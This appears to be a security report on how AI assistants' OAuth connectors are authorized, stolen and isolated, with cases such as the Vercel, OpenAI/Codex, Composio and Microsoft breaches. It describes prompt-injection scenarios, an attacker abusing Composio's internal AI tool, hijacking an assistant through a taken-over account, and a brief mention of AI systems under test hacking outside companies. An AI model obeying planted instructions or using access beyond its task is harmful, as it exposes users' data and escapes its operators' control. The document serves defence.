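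One of those servers may belong to an attacker. In a *mix-up attack*, Ben starts to connect a connector that looks harmless, and its authorization server redirects his browser to Atlassian's real sign-in page. He approves, and Atlassian returns a one-time code to the client. The client treats the code as coming from the attacker's server, so it sends the code there, and the attacker can try to exchange it for a token to Ben's Jira. Under the new revision, authorization servers should include their own address with the code. If they do, the client must check that the address matches the server it started the sign-in with before it sends the code. The defence fails if the legitimate server omits its address, which the standard still allows.

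A second change covers the credentials a client uses to prove its own identity. The client must store them separately for each authorization server, never send them to a different one, and register again if a service moves to a new authorization server.

The revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client automatically obtains a new ID from each authorization server. In its replacement, the client's ID is a web address where the client publishes a description of itself. The old method will remain available for at least twelve months. It never worked with Anthropic's enterprise-managed connections, because the identity provider puts a fixed client ID in every ID-JAG and an ID created during registration can't match it.

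The protocol no longer has sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished order, gives the client an identifier to send back. Under the security guide, servers must not treat that identifier as proof of who is calling, and should tie it to the user in the access token. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the identifier could change another person's order.

### Keeping work and personal accounts apart

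An employee can mistakenly connect a work account to a personal one. Ben might use the company's Claude but pick his private Notion account on the sign-in page, and Claude could then save customer notes where his employer can't reach them. Or he might connect his private Claude account to the company's Jira, which would let an assistant outside the employer's control read company tasks.

Enterprise-managed authorization deals well with the first case. The identity provider confirms Ben's work identity, so he never sees a page where he could choose another account. Anthropic lets administrators require a connector to connect only through the identity provider, and Slack cites work-only sign-in as a benefit of its own version. The administrator has to turn off ordinary browser sign-in, though. If it stays on, Claude asks the employee to sign in individually whenever the managed route fails,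 according to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*. This keeps people working when the identity provider has a problem, but it also brings back the choice of account. The requirement covers one connector at a time, and employees can still add personal connectors to other services.

The second case is harder because, as with the Microsoft 365 connector, the company's settings in Claude don't apply to Ben's private account. Okta lists this case as one of the two problems its system solves for participating services. The private account never signed in through Okta, so it has no ID token to trade for an ID-JAG. But Ben could still connect it through Jira's ordinary consent page if that page remains open to work accounts. The protocol allows an MCP server to require the enterprise-managed flow, so the protection seems to depend on whether the service does that and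 closes the consent page to work accounts.

### Test accounts for a test deployment

The policy check in step 3 could also keep an unfinished assistant away from real accounts. This is an inference from the draft standard and the vendors' set-up guides, none of which describes this use.

Ana's staging assistant sorts customer complaints. The company could register it with the identity provider as an application separate from any production assistant, and allow only a few invented employees to use it. The policy considers both the application and the person, so the identity provider would refuse Ana if she signed in with her work account. If she signed in as one of the invented employees, the ID-JAG would identify that person, and the service would issue a token for that person's synthetic account. The account may have to exist beforehand. Exa, a search company, says its version of the flow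 never creates accounts.

This arrangement depends on the list of permitted users, and an administrator in a hurry might add Ana to it. A stricter design would use a separate test tenant at the identity provider, with its own issuer address, and a test workspace at the service that trusts only that issuer. The production workspace has registered a different issuer, so the first check in step 5 would reject every token from the test tenant, whoever was on the list.

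Anthropic's instructions for connector developers come closest to this. They tell developers to register the issuer in a test workspace, suggest a staging copy of the MCP server, and include a check that the service refuses unregistered issuers. These steps are meant to test whether the sign-in works. The instructions also allow the developer to test from the company's own Claude organisation, so following them doesn't by itself keep real accounts out.

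The design also wouldn't help if the staging assistant could get access another way. Ana could still press "connect mailbox" on an ordinary consent page or paste an API key into the settings. No mail provider supported the extension at its launch, so preventing her original mistake would still require controls on the mail provider's side. Her team would also have to build the flow into the assistant, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as expensive and fragile when every internal tool does it separately.

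### Early adoption

The flow works only if the identity provider, the client and the service's authorization server all support it. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and in August 2026 it was still the only one that worked with Claude. Anthropic offered the feature in beta from June in Claude's chat application, Claude Code and Cowork. Plushcap's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA*, a summary of a WorkOS article, dates the feature's general release to August 24. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, included a preview in version 1.123, released on June 3.

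Seven services took part in the launch: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Slack and Notion have since published set-up instructions. A service could be listed before its support was generally available, as with Atlassian, which described its own as a private beta.

The largest deployment with a published number is at Ramp, which makes business spending software. Cameron Leavenworth, an IT engineer there, says the feature has connected tools for 2,000 employees, and that new employees, who used to face a series of consent pages, now find their tools connected on the first day. Hubspot and Webflow are also introducing the feature. These accounts come from Anthropic's own announcement and concern convenience. None includes figures for mistaken connections prevented or for how quickly access ended when somebody left.

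This convenience makes least privilege harder to maintain. An employee who used to connect two services may now start with ten, and an attacker who plants an instruction in any document Claude reads could try to use all of them. Administrators can limit this risk by giving each connector only to the roles that need it, and Anthropic suggests trying a connector with a single team first.

### What happens after the token

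The identity provider's role ends once the service issues the access token. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* reports that the protocol's own guide warns of this limit. The extension determines who may connect to a server and with which scopes, but it doesn't inspect later traffic or authorise individual actions.

Suppose Ben's token includes a scope for editing Jira tasks, and someone outside the company has planted an instruction in a customer's message telling the model to close every open task. If the model follows it, Claude sends valid requests with a valid token, and Atlassian carries them out wherever Ben has the right to close tasks. Okta approved the connection that morning but receives none of these requests, so any check on each action has to come from Claude or Atlassian.

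## The Vercel and OpenAI break-ins of 2026 and the theft of connected access

Atlassian closes Ben's tasks because the request comes with a valid token. It would do the same for a thief who had copied the token, or who had taken over Ben's Claude account and typed the request there. In 2026 an attacker used a copied token to get into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. A few months later, security researchers reached OpenAI's internal code by taking over an employee's account and instructing the assistant connected to it.

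Thieves had already stolen tokens on a large scale in August 2025, when they took OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat assistant owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own customers, so the thieves could export those records without breaking into Salesforce. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft affected over 700 organisations. The thieves then searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys.

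### Vercel and Context.ai

Context.ai, a small AI company, released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). The two companies' own statements give this sequence:

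1. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in the part of Amazon's cloud where the suite ran. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer, and shut down the suite and its servers.
2. Before the shutdown, the intruder had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from Vercel.
3. With one of these tokens, the attacker got into Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's Google account there.
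4. From the Google account, the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account, then Vercel's internal systems, and finally settings that belonged to Vercel's customers.
5. Both companies published statements on April 19, 2026. Vercel (2026) kept updating its bulletin and declared the incident closed on October 16.

Neither company dates the intrusion at Vercel, and press and industry accounts differ. The security company Trend Micro traces the break-in to malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026, but an earlier version of its analysis put the start in June 2024.

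Vercel and Context.ai also emphasise different failures. Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai. Context.ai adds that Vercel's Google settings seem to have let an employee grant broad permissions. Both can be right, since the employee could not have granted them if Vercel's Workspace administrator had blocked it.

How the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account is also unclear. Many services let people sign in through Google or with a link sent by email, so someone who controls a mailbox can often get into other accounts. Vercel hasn't said whether that happened here.

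The customer settings were *environment variables*, named values that a hosting platform passes to a program when it runs. Developers commonly use them for credentials, such as a database password or a payment company's API key. Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading the value back. The attacker used Vercel's systems to decrypt the unmarked variables to plain text.

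The label "non-sensitive" therefore described how Vercel stored a value and didn't indicate how much harm a stolen value could do. A production database password counted as non-sensitive if the developer who saved it didn't mark it as sensitive. Vercel advised customers to treat every API key, token, database credential and signing key among these variables as exposed and replace it. It warned that deleting a project, or even the whole account, would not be enough, because a stolen database password works until somebody changes it.

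Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers. It then searched its logs for requests that had read environment variables and found a few more affected accounts. It hasn't published a total. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, it also checked the software packages it publishes, which many other companies build into their own products, and found no tampering.

### OpenAI and the forum sign-in

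OpenAI's public help forum runs on software from Discourse. Visitors can choose "Sign in with OpenAI" instead of creating a forum password, and OpenAI's sign-in system then gives the forum a token. The forum only needs to learn who the visitor is, so the token should not work anywhere else, a limit that audience binding is meant to enforce. But according to C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*, these tokens had more permissions than the forum needed and also gave access to the visitor's accounts with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

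Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron suspected that the forum might lead further into OpenAI. Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, give the times for July 25, 2026, in UTC:

- Between 5:00 and 6:00, they took control of the forum's server through a flaw in its software.
- Between 8:00 and 10:00, they reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws.
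- Between 13:30 and 15:30, they entered the account of an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its code. They had Codex open a harmless *pull request*, a proposed change that somebody must accept before it takes effect, in OpenAI's main internal repository. Then they stopped all testing.
- At 22:49, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side, about 14 hours after the first report.

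OpenAI narrowed the permissions on forum sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions, a company spokesperson said in CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. On September 1, OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500, noting that the money was for the flaw in its own sign-in system and that its programme excluded tests of the forum. The researchers published their account on September 13.

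The researchers chose the pull request to prove their access without learning anything confidential. OpenAI's later review found that they had read a limited amount of metadata and some commits (records of code changes), according to C5N. The researchers told CBS News, in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, that they could also have read the employees' ChatGPT conversations and used connected applications, including Slack and email.

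### Copying a token and giving orders

The researchers took tokens from the forum's server, so both break-ins began with copied credentials. ABC Color's *Un equipo de investigadores jaqueó a OpenAI con Claude* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says those tokens gave access to OpenAI's GitHub service. In the researchers' own account, however, the tokens gave access to ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and Codex reached GitHub through its own connection. They never describe holding a GitHub credential. By contrast, the attacker at Vercel held the Google token itself and did not need Context.ai's agents.

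| | Copying the token | Giving orders to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Vercel | OpenAI |
| What the intruder controls | The token | The user's account with the assistant |
| Where the requests come from | Any machine, unless something ties the token to one | The assistant's usual servers |
| What the intruder can do | Anything that the scopes and the user's rights allow | Whatever the assistant's tools can do within the same limits |
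| What ends the access | Expiry or revocation of the token | Ending the intruder's sessions, or disconnecting the connector |

A hijacked assistant looks the same to the connected system as it did before the hijacking. GitHub, for example, receives a request from OpenAI's servers, with a properly issued credential, for an employee who uses Codex regularly. A rule that accepts tokens only from certain network addresses would stop a thief who uses a copied token from their own computer, but it would not stop the hijacker.

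An intruder in the account can also do more than an attacker who plants an instruction in a document. When Claude asks an employee to confirm a message before sending it, the attacker needs the employee to approve it, but an intruder can approve it directly. The intruder can also read old conversations, which may contain text that the connectors fetched weeks earlier, without making any new requests to the mail service.

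Someone who hijacks an assistant can do only what the assistant is allowed to do. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that GitHub lets a company restrict an application to selected repositories and choose whether it may read or write. These settings apply to a whole repository, so they can't limit an assistant to certain folders in OpenAI's *monorepo*, a large repository that holds the code of many projects. GitHub can also require a review before anyone merges a change, which would probably have held up a malicious pull request but wouldn't stop an intruder from reading the code. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, would move code to a separate repository where projects need different levels of protection.

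### Composio

Composio runs connectors for other companies. It can handle sign-in to Gmail, GitHub and many other services for developers who build AI agents, and it stores the resulting tokens. In May 2026, an attacker broke in and stole some of them. According to Composio's detailed account (2026), the attacker first sent commands to internal tools and then copied tokens.

The attacker first abused an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported failed connectors. This gave them access to another system, which repaired such failures automatically. They then registered malicious tools and eventually ran their own code in the *sandbox*, the closed-off area where Composio executes tool calls. The repair system evidently had far more access than a monitoring tool needs.

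Composio lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail and a few dozen for other services. It says these were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it had more than 1.5 million. It describes many of the leaked connections as its own test accounts, but marks only 19 that way in its table. One of the stolen GitHub tokens belonged to Composio and gave access to its production code.

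The attacker probably also reached a cache, a store of recently used data, that contained 5,241 API keys. Customers' programs use these keys to identify themselves to Composio, and each key could give access to many people's connections. Composio deleted every API key created before the evening of May 22, although this would break the products of any customer who hadn't created a new one in time.

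The theft also affected people who may never have heard of Composio. Hyperagent, which makes AI agents, used Composio to connect them to other services, and nobody had broken into Hyperagent's own systems. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that late on May 21, Composio indicated to Hyperagent that the attacker had taken GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of the company's customers.

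The attacker also used some Composio employees' Gmail tokens to get into other internal systems. Those systems offered *magic links*, emailed links that sign in whoever clicks them, so anyone who could read the mailbox could request a link and enter without a password. Composio traced this abuse to its staging system. It recommends that other companies turn off magic links for secondary systems.

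### Vaults and handles

Credential isolation can begin with a *vault*, a separate service that stores credentials in encrypted form and controls their use. The assistant's program keeps only a *handle*, a reference such as "connection 17", which means nothing to the mail service. If Ana's assistant worked this way, a request would go as follows:

1. Ana agrees on the mail provider's page, and the provider sends the tokens to the vault. The assistant's own database never receives them.
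2. The vault gives the assistant's program a handle for Ana's mailbox.
3. When the model writes a tool call, the program sends it with the handle to a *proxy*, a go-between that has permission to fetch tokens from the vault.
4. The proxy checks that this program may use this handle and that it allows the requested action. It then attaches the token and calls the mail service.
5. The proxy removes any credentials from the reply and returns the messages.

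A thief who copies the assistant's database or logs finds only handles. The proxy should refuse a handle sent by an unknown program. Otherwise the handle is just another bearer token, so the check in step 4 matters as much as the encryption.

Composio's changes after the breach follow the same approach. Its developer interface could previously return a user's access token, but it now hides the token even if a customer has switched masking off. Composio has also promoted a feature called Proxy Execute, which lets a customer's program send requests through Composio instead of handling the token itself. Its storage measures include *envelope encryption*, which locks each secret with its own key and locks that key with a master key kept elsewhere, so a copy of the database is useless without the master key. Composio also stores its customers' API keys as *hashes*, scrambled versions that nobody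 can turn back into the original. It can check an incoming key by comparing its hash with the one on file.

Hashing can't protect the Gmail and GitHub tokens, because Composio must send Google or GitHub the original. The token must be readable somewhere when it is used, and an intruder who controls that place can take it. Composio's attacker ran code in the sandbox that executed the tools. Keeping tokens out of the sandbox and attaching them in the proxy would have given that attacker less to copy.

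It is unclear whether a vault would have protected Vercel, because Context.ai hasn't described how it stored its tokens. If the intruder took them from an ordinary database, a vault with a separate master key could have prevented the copying. If the intruder controlled the suite's program, they could still have asked the proxy for the Vercel employee's mail, but only from inside Context.ai's systems. Closing those systems in March would then have cut off the access, whereas a copied token keeps working after the server that stored it is shut down.

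Even the best vault available would not have changed the outcome of the OpenAI case. A vault lets Codex use a GitHub credential when its user asks, and the researchers made their requests as that user. A vault also does not help if the agent can open a file that contains another copy of the credential, as in the PocketOS case of 2026.

A drawback of vaults is that one company ends up holding many people's credentials. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* blames the spread of the Vercel incident on this arrangement, in which an outside service stores long-lived tokens with broad permissions and becomes the obvious target. Arcade sells a competing way to connect agents, but Composio's million and a half connections support its argument. One remedy, which Composio offers as an option, is to let each customer keep its own master key, so that a break-in at the vault's operator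 doesn't unlock everything. Composio has also introduced Shared Connections, which let all of a team's agents use one connection and so bring back the problems of the shared account.

### Short lifetimes

How long an attacker can use a GitHub connection through Codex depends on the kind of attack. In March 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust reported a flaw in Codex that could have exposed GitHub tokens. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), Codex used short-lived tokens for its tasks. A copied token would therefore have worked for only a limited time. In July, the researchers from Hacktron faced no such limit on GitHub access, because the employee's connection was still in place and Codex could presumably get a new token whenever it needed one.

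A short lifetime on the forum's tokens would have helped more. The researchers needed tokens that ChatGPT would still accept, so a one-hour lifetime would have limited the risk to people who had signed in shortly before or during the break-in. But the researchers controlled the forum's server, so they could have collected new tokens as more people signed in.

How much a limit on token lifetimes would have helped Vercel depends on which token the attacker copied, and Context.ai mentions only "OAuth tokens". An access token would have expired within the hour. A refresh token would have stayed usable for much longer, because the application credentials needed to use it were probably on the same servers at Context.ai. A lifetime limit on the refresh token, such as the seven days that Google sets for applications in "Testing" status, would have forced the attacker to act quickly.

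Attackers can act quickly. Vercel noted how quickly its intruder moved, and Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity over about eight hours. The Hacktron team went from the first discovery to the pull request in under three days with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, and Pedhapati told CBS News that the work would have taken two or three months without them. An hour-long token gives such an attacker enough time to find a credential that lasts longer. The attacker at Vercel moved from a Google account to customers' API keys, and many API keys never expire. Once the attacker had those keys, the expiry of the Google token no longer protected the customers.

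### A connector for each environment

A company can also register separate connectors for test and production, each with its own credentials and accounts, so that the test connector holds no production token that could be stolen. The Vercel employee's experiment with Context.ai had the same weakness as the first version of Ana's assistant. A trial account filled with invented documents would probably have been enough to judge whether the AI Office Suite made good presentations, and the thief would have found only those documents.

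Someone could abuse Composio employees' real Gmail tokens from the company's staging system. Synthetic mailboxes would have prevented this, because a magic link (an emailed sign-in link) sent to an invented person can't open a real person's account. The systems that offered magic links would also have had to deny access to the invented people.

OpenAI's forum was a live public site, not a test environment, but OpenAI could have kept it separate in the same way. The forum's tokens belonged to an outside company's server that handled image uploads from strangers, and they gave access to accounts connected to OpenAI's own code. Narrowing the tokens' permissions separated the server from the code.

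A separate connector can also limit what a hijacker reaches through an assistant. Avakian recommends giving coding agents their own identities, with short-lived credentials and the narrowest possible repository permissions, instead of an employee's access. An agent that reviews documentation could then have a connector that reads one repository, even though the employee directing it might be able to open fifty. Somebody who hijacked the employee's account would still reach only that one through the agent. This works less well for a general assistant, which is useful because it can reach most of what its user can.

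### Revocation

Revocation means telling the service that issued a token to stop accepting it. Composio warns its customers that deleting a connection in its own system doesn't necessarily revoke the token, which may still work at Google or GitHub until somebody revokes it there. When Context.ai closed its servers in March, that didn't necessarily revoke tokens either. The company didn't yet know that tokens had been stolen, so it had no reason to warn the people whose accounts they opened.

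Composio says it was unable to revoke just under 5% of its connections. For some applications that a Workspace administrator had approved for a whole company, Google reported that the token was "not revocable" even though it still worked, so the administrator had to remove the application instead. Composio also couldn't replace most API keys, because only the person who had created a key could do so. It asked more than 50 providers to cancel exposed credentials themselves.

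A company can revoke only the credentials it knows about. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so that other administrators could search for it, since the theft may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. Avakian suggests that security teams start with an inventory of which credential each agent uses, whose identity it represents, and which repositories and other systems it can reach. Plumb quotes him as saying that if nobody can answer these questions quickly, "that's probably the first problem to fix".

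Revocation has to cover every credential and session the intruder obtained, as well as the first token. Cancelling the employee's Google token would not have invalidated the database passwords that the attacker had already read, so each Vercel customer had to replace its own. At OpenAI, cancelling the GitHub token that Codex was using would have achieved little while the researchers were still in the account, because their next task could have started with a new token. OpenAI had to end the sessions that the forum's tokens had opened.

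## Microsoft's test tenant and the test application that could read production email

Companies also lose track of credentials for software they built themselves. On January 19, 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a Russian state hacking group had read the email of some of its senior leaders after guessing the password of an old test account. The intrusion did not involve AI, but the group used an OAuth application to get from the test environment to the mail. An AI assistant's connector is usually an OAuth application too, so an intruder could use an old test connector in the same way.

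### From a test account to the executives' mail

Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In a longer account on January 25, Microsoft (2024) described what the group did:

1. In late November 2023, it began a *password spray*, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. To avoid notice, it picked a limited number of accounts, made few attempts, and sent them through internet addresses that ordinary people also use.
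2. One guess opened an old account in a test tenant. The account had no multi-factor authentication, so the password was enough.
3. From there, the group found and took over an old test application that had "elevated access" to Microsoft's corporate environment.
4. It created more OAuth applications of its own. It also created a new user account in the corporate environment and used it to consent to them.
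5. It used the old test application to give the new applications a role called full_access_as_app, which allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online.
6. The new applications signed in to Exchange Online and collected mail.

Microsoft noticed the attack on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after the password spray began. By then the group had got into what Microsoft called a very small percentage of its corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of employees in the cybersecurity and legal departments. The group copied some emails and attachments, and it seems to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about the group.

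In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached its source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen mail to gain further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some emails contained passwords or other secrets that Microsoft and its customers had exchanged, so Microsoft had to warn those customers. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had broken into the systems it hosts for customers.

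### Why the application's rights mattered most

The test account was in a separate tenant, which should have kept an intruder away from corporate mail. The old application connected the two.

An application in Entra is registered in one tenant, its *home tenant*, where developers can add the credentials it signs in with. In every tenant that uses it, the application also has a *service principal*, a local entry that determines what it can do there. In Microsoft's example, a company called Adatum develops a personnel application that two other companies use. Each customer has its own service principal, with the permissions its administrator granted. This is an ordinary arrangement, and Claude's Microsoft 365 connector depends on it.

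Andy Robbins, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, explains in *Microsoft Breach* (2024) that a credential stored in an application's home tenant also lets its holder sign in as that application in every other tenant where the application has a service principal. He takes Microsoft's word "compromise" to mean that the group added a new credential to the old test application. That would have let the group enter the corporate tenant as the application, without guessing anyone's password there.

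In its account, Microsoft doesn't say which permissions "elevated access" included. Robbins inferred them from step 5. An application can give roles to other applications only if it holds one of a few very powerful permissions. Robbins thinks the most likely one is AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, which lets an application grant itself any other application permission without going through the consent process. If this is right, the group had complete control of the corporate tenant and could have read every mailbox in it. Microsoft has confirmed only that the group read a smaller number of them.

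The old application's rights determined what an intruder could read, and its registration in the test tenant made its credential easier to steal. If it had stayed there but had no rights in the corporate tenant, the same guessed password would have given the group access to the test tenant only. If Microsoft had registered it in the corporate tenant with the same rights, an intruder would first have needed a better-protected account, but a stolen credential would have opened the same mail.

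Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped the password guess, and Microsoft says its rules would require it if the same team set up the test tenant today. But an intruder who got into the tenant another way could still have used the same application.

The mailbox role, a form of application access, was also much broader than most software needs. Microsoft recommends an Exchange Online feature that limits an application to named mailboxes. With it, an AI assistant that sorts a company's complaints could run under its own identity and still reach only the complaints inbox.

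Microsoft has since removed many old applications and tenants. Its September 2024 progress report, *Securing our future* (2024), put the number at 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. It also described a new system that gives test tenants secure settings from the start and strictly limits how long they exist. In July 2026, *Securing our future* (2026) put the number of unused applications at 1.4 million and advised other companies to list and classify every tenant they own.

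Few companies have that many, but finding a single dangerous one can be tedious. Robbins advises administrators to look for powerful applications whose home tenant isn't their own, and to ask why each one is there. Some are legitimate, such as those from Okta. In early 2024, Microsoft's administration pages didn't show an application's home tenant or the names of its most powerful permissions, so Robbins explained how to find both with the browser's developer tools.

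### A credential that reaches live data

Midnight Blizzard started in a test environment and worked its way to production data. Production data can also come to the test environment, and it does so in three ways. A credential in the test environment may open a live system, somebody may copy live records into the test environment, or data from an earlier connection may stay there after the connection ends. (AI agents can cross the boundary too: in July 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) reported, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI systems under test had hacked outside companies.)

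Ana's assistant reached production email through the credential it got when she connected her own mailbox to a staging server. Some products include testing with a real person's access as a standard feature. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, developers check an agent by running a *test set*, a list of questions whose answers the tool grades. Microsoft's *Change the details of a test set* explains that the agent reads its sources with the credentials of a connected account. The developer chooses the account, because a director and an intern can open different documents and the agent should answer each accordingly.

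Suppose a developer runs the test set with a director's account. The intersection rule works as intended, so the director's rights limit what the agent retrieves. But the results may quote the director's documents, and Microsoft warns that every developer who can open the test results can see this information. The sharing settings of the test results determine who can open them.

A test credential can also open live data because it belongs to the live system. In June 2025, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry looked into McHire, a recruitment service that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with Olivia, an AI assistant made by Paradox.ai. ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how they found a small sign-in link for Paradox staff and tried "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox.

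The invented restaurant was in the same system as the real ones. The researchers applied for a job there and watched how the site fetched their application. The request contained a number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered it, the site returned a real applicant's details, because the server didn't check whether they were allowed to see that record. If the invented restaurant had been in a separate copy of McHire, the same weak password and flaw would have revealed only invented applicants.

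The researchers estimate that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that they viewed the details of five people, and that most of the chat records contained no personal information. Paradox's description of the records suggests that the researchers' estimate is too high, but the company gives no number of its own. It admits that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that it should have closed the account.

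### Copies of live records

An assistant with properly restricted credentials can still expose real customer data if the test environment contains it. Suppose Ana's company copies its live customer records into its staging database so that the complaints look realistic, or makes a *sandbox* (a test copy) of its customer relationship management (CRM) system that includes the customer records. Ana's assistant gets a credential that works only in staging, so it can't reach any production system. But when Ana asks it for this week's angriest complaint, it answers with a real person's name and telephone number.

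Limits on a production token don't protect production data that has been copied into staging, because the assistant never uses that token to read it. Revoking a credential doesn't delete the copy. The rules that protect the records in production may not apply in staging. In the live CRM system, Ben might see only his own customers, while everyone who works on staging may share one database account that shows them all. If a customer asks the company to erase their record, somebody has to remember to delete it from staging too. Copied messages can also include passwords that customers once sent to the support team, like the secrets Midnight Blizzard found in Microsoft's email.

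*Personal Data Breaches*, a guidance page from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), states that testing software with personal data counts as processing it, so a company that does this must meet all its obligations under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company must protect the data according to the risk to the people in it, and calling the system a test doesn't lower that risk.

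The regulator adds that the risk can be higher than in production, because development work often involves extra contractors, different cloud providers, unproven code and new technology. An unfinished AI assistant may involve all of these at once, since each question can send customers' records to the company that runs the model. The regulator also warns that attackers can get into other systems through test systems that companies forget and leave open to the internet.

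The same page quotes stricter guidelines from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Under these guidelines, institutions should avoid testing with samples of real personal data and should use artificial data where possible, or data that keeps the structure of real records without containing any. If a careful analysis finds that neither is adequate, the institution must record which real data it will use, keep this to a minimum, and add safeguards. Using sensitive data, such as health data, requires the explicit consent of the people concerned.

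According to the guidelines, an institution can't use data for purposes other than those it collected it for. The EU's highest court has since been slightly more permissive with companies. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customer data into a new database to run tests and fix technical errors. On October 20, 2022, the court found that such a copy can be compatible with the GDPR's limits on purpose, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*. As the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, Digi needed to correct the errors to carry out its contracts with the same customers, so the tests served the purpose for which it had collected the data. But lawful processing can become unlawful over time, so a company has to delete such a copy once it no longer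 needs it for testing.

The Digi case did not involve AI, and it probably helps a company with an AI assistant only in some situations. Using a few real complaints to find out why a live assistant sends them to the wrong department resembles what Digi did. Loading ten years of complaints into staging to see whether a new assistant would be useful has less to do with why customers gave their details, so the company would need a better justification.

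### Data that stays behind

When Ana replaced her own mailbox with a synthetic account, she stopped the assistant from fetching more of her mail. The messages it had already fetched might still have been in the staging logs, and fetched messages can end up in several other places.

Text that a connector retrieves can remain in the chat history. Anthropic says that its Microsoft 365 connector doesn't cache file content and that documents stay in the customer's tenant, but also that it retains the connector's results when they are part of a stored chat. If an employee tries the connector on a real contract and disconnects it the next day, Claude can't search for the contract again, but the employee can still read the retrieved text in the chat.

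Developers who build their own assistants usually also keep *traces*, step-by-step records of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. Traces include the retrieved text, which helps developers find out why an answer went wrong. A trace from a test with a real mailbox therefore contains real mail, and anyone who can open the debugging tool may be able to read it.

Evaluation sets can keep data for longer because developers rerun them on each new version of an assistant. Copilot Studio can write test questions automatically by reading the agent's sources through a connected account, and Microsoft warns that the questions can include sensitive information from that account. A developer who later switches to a synthetic account could therefore still have real data in the questions. Microsoft's instructions list deleting a test set and deleting its results as separate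 steps, so a developer who wants to clear the data should check both.

An assistant's memory, the notes it carries from one conversation to the next, is easier to overlook because people may never open it. Anthropic says its Claude add-ins for Microsoft Office clear their working notes for long conversations at the start of every session, but the Outlook add-in keeps a writing style it has learned, the user's preferences for drafts, and a scratchpad. If Ana tried the Outlook add-in on her real mailbox and then switched to an invented one under the same user profile, it might still draft in a style learned from her real emails.

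### What blocks each route, and the cost in realism

A separate test tenant is the strongest protection against a credential that reaches live data, as long as no application connects it to the corporate tenant. Microsoft (2026) now tells companies not to use an application in production if they defined it in a test tenant, which rules out the arrangement that Midnight Blizzard exploited. It also says testers can sign in with guest accounts, which rely on their ordinary work credentials, or with local accounts that exist only in the test tenant. Guest accounts are more convenient, but someone who takes over an employee's work account can also get into the test tenant. Local accounts require the company to manage separate passwords, second proofs of identity and sometimes devices.

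A second tenant also needs monitoring, security rules and perhaps extra licences. Microsoft says some tests don't require one, since Azure, its cloud platform, can separate test and production resources within a single tenant. That separation helps less with an assistant that searches mail and files, because what the assistant can reach depends on the tenant's accounts and permissions.

A new test tenant is unrealistic because it lacks the access that builds up in a real company over time. It has no project site that somebody opened to all staff in 2019 and forgot, so a search there can't show what the assistant would find in production. A company can make the tenant more lifelike by adding thousands of invented users and groups. Microsoft suggests keeping enough of them to match the volume of the real directory, and says that a tenant for rehearsing changes may closely mirror production.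 But it also warns that attackers can learn about production from such a tenant, so a more faithful copy needs better protection.

A company can avoid the risks of copied records by testing with invented ones. These contain nobody's personal data, so the company can share them with testers and model providers without exposing a customer. But they are only as varied as the people or programs that wrote them, and two hundred invented complaints may not include one written in three languages with a photograph of a fax attached.

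Some companies therefore generate artificial records from real ones. This keeps more of the variety but also some of the risk, because an unusual record can still point to a real person. In *Synthetic data*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests removing such outliers or using *differential privacy*, a mathematical method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. It cautions that this can make the data less useful and its characteristics less predictable. The outliers that a company removes to protect people may also be the cases where an assistant is most likely to fail.

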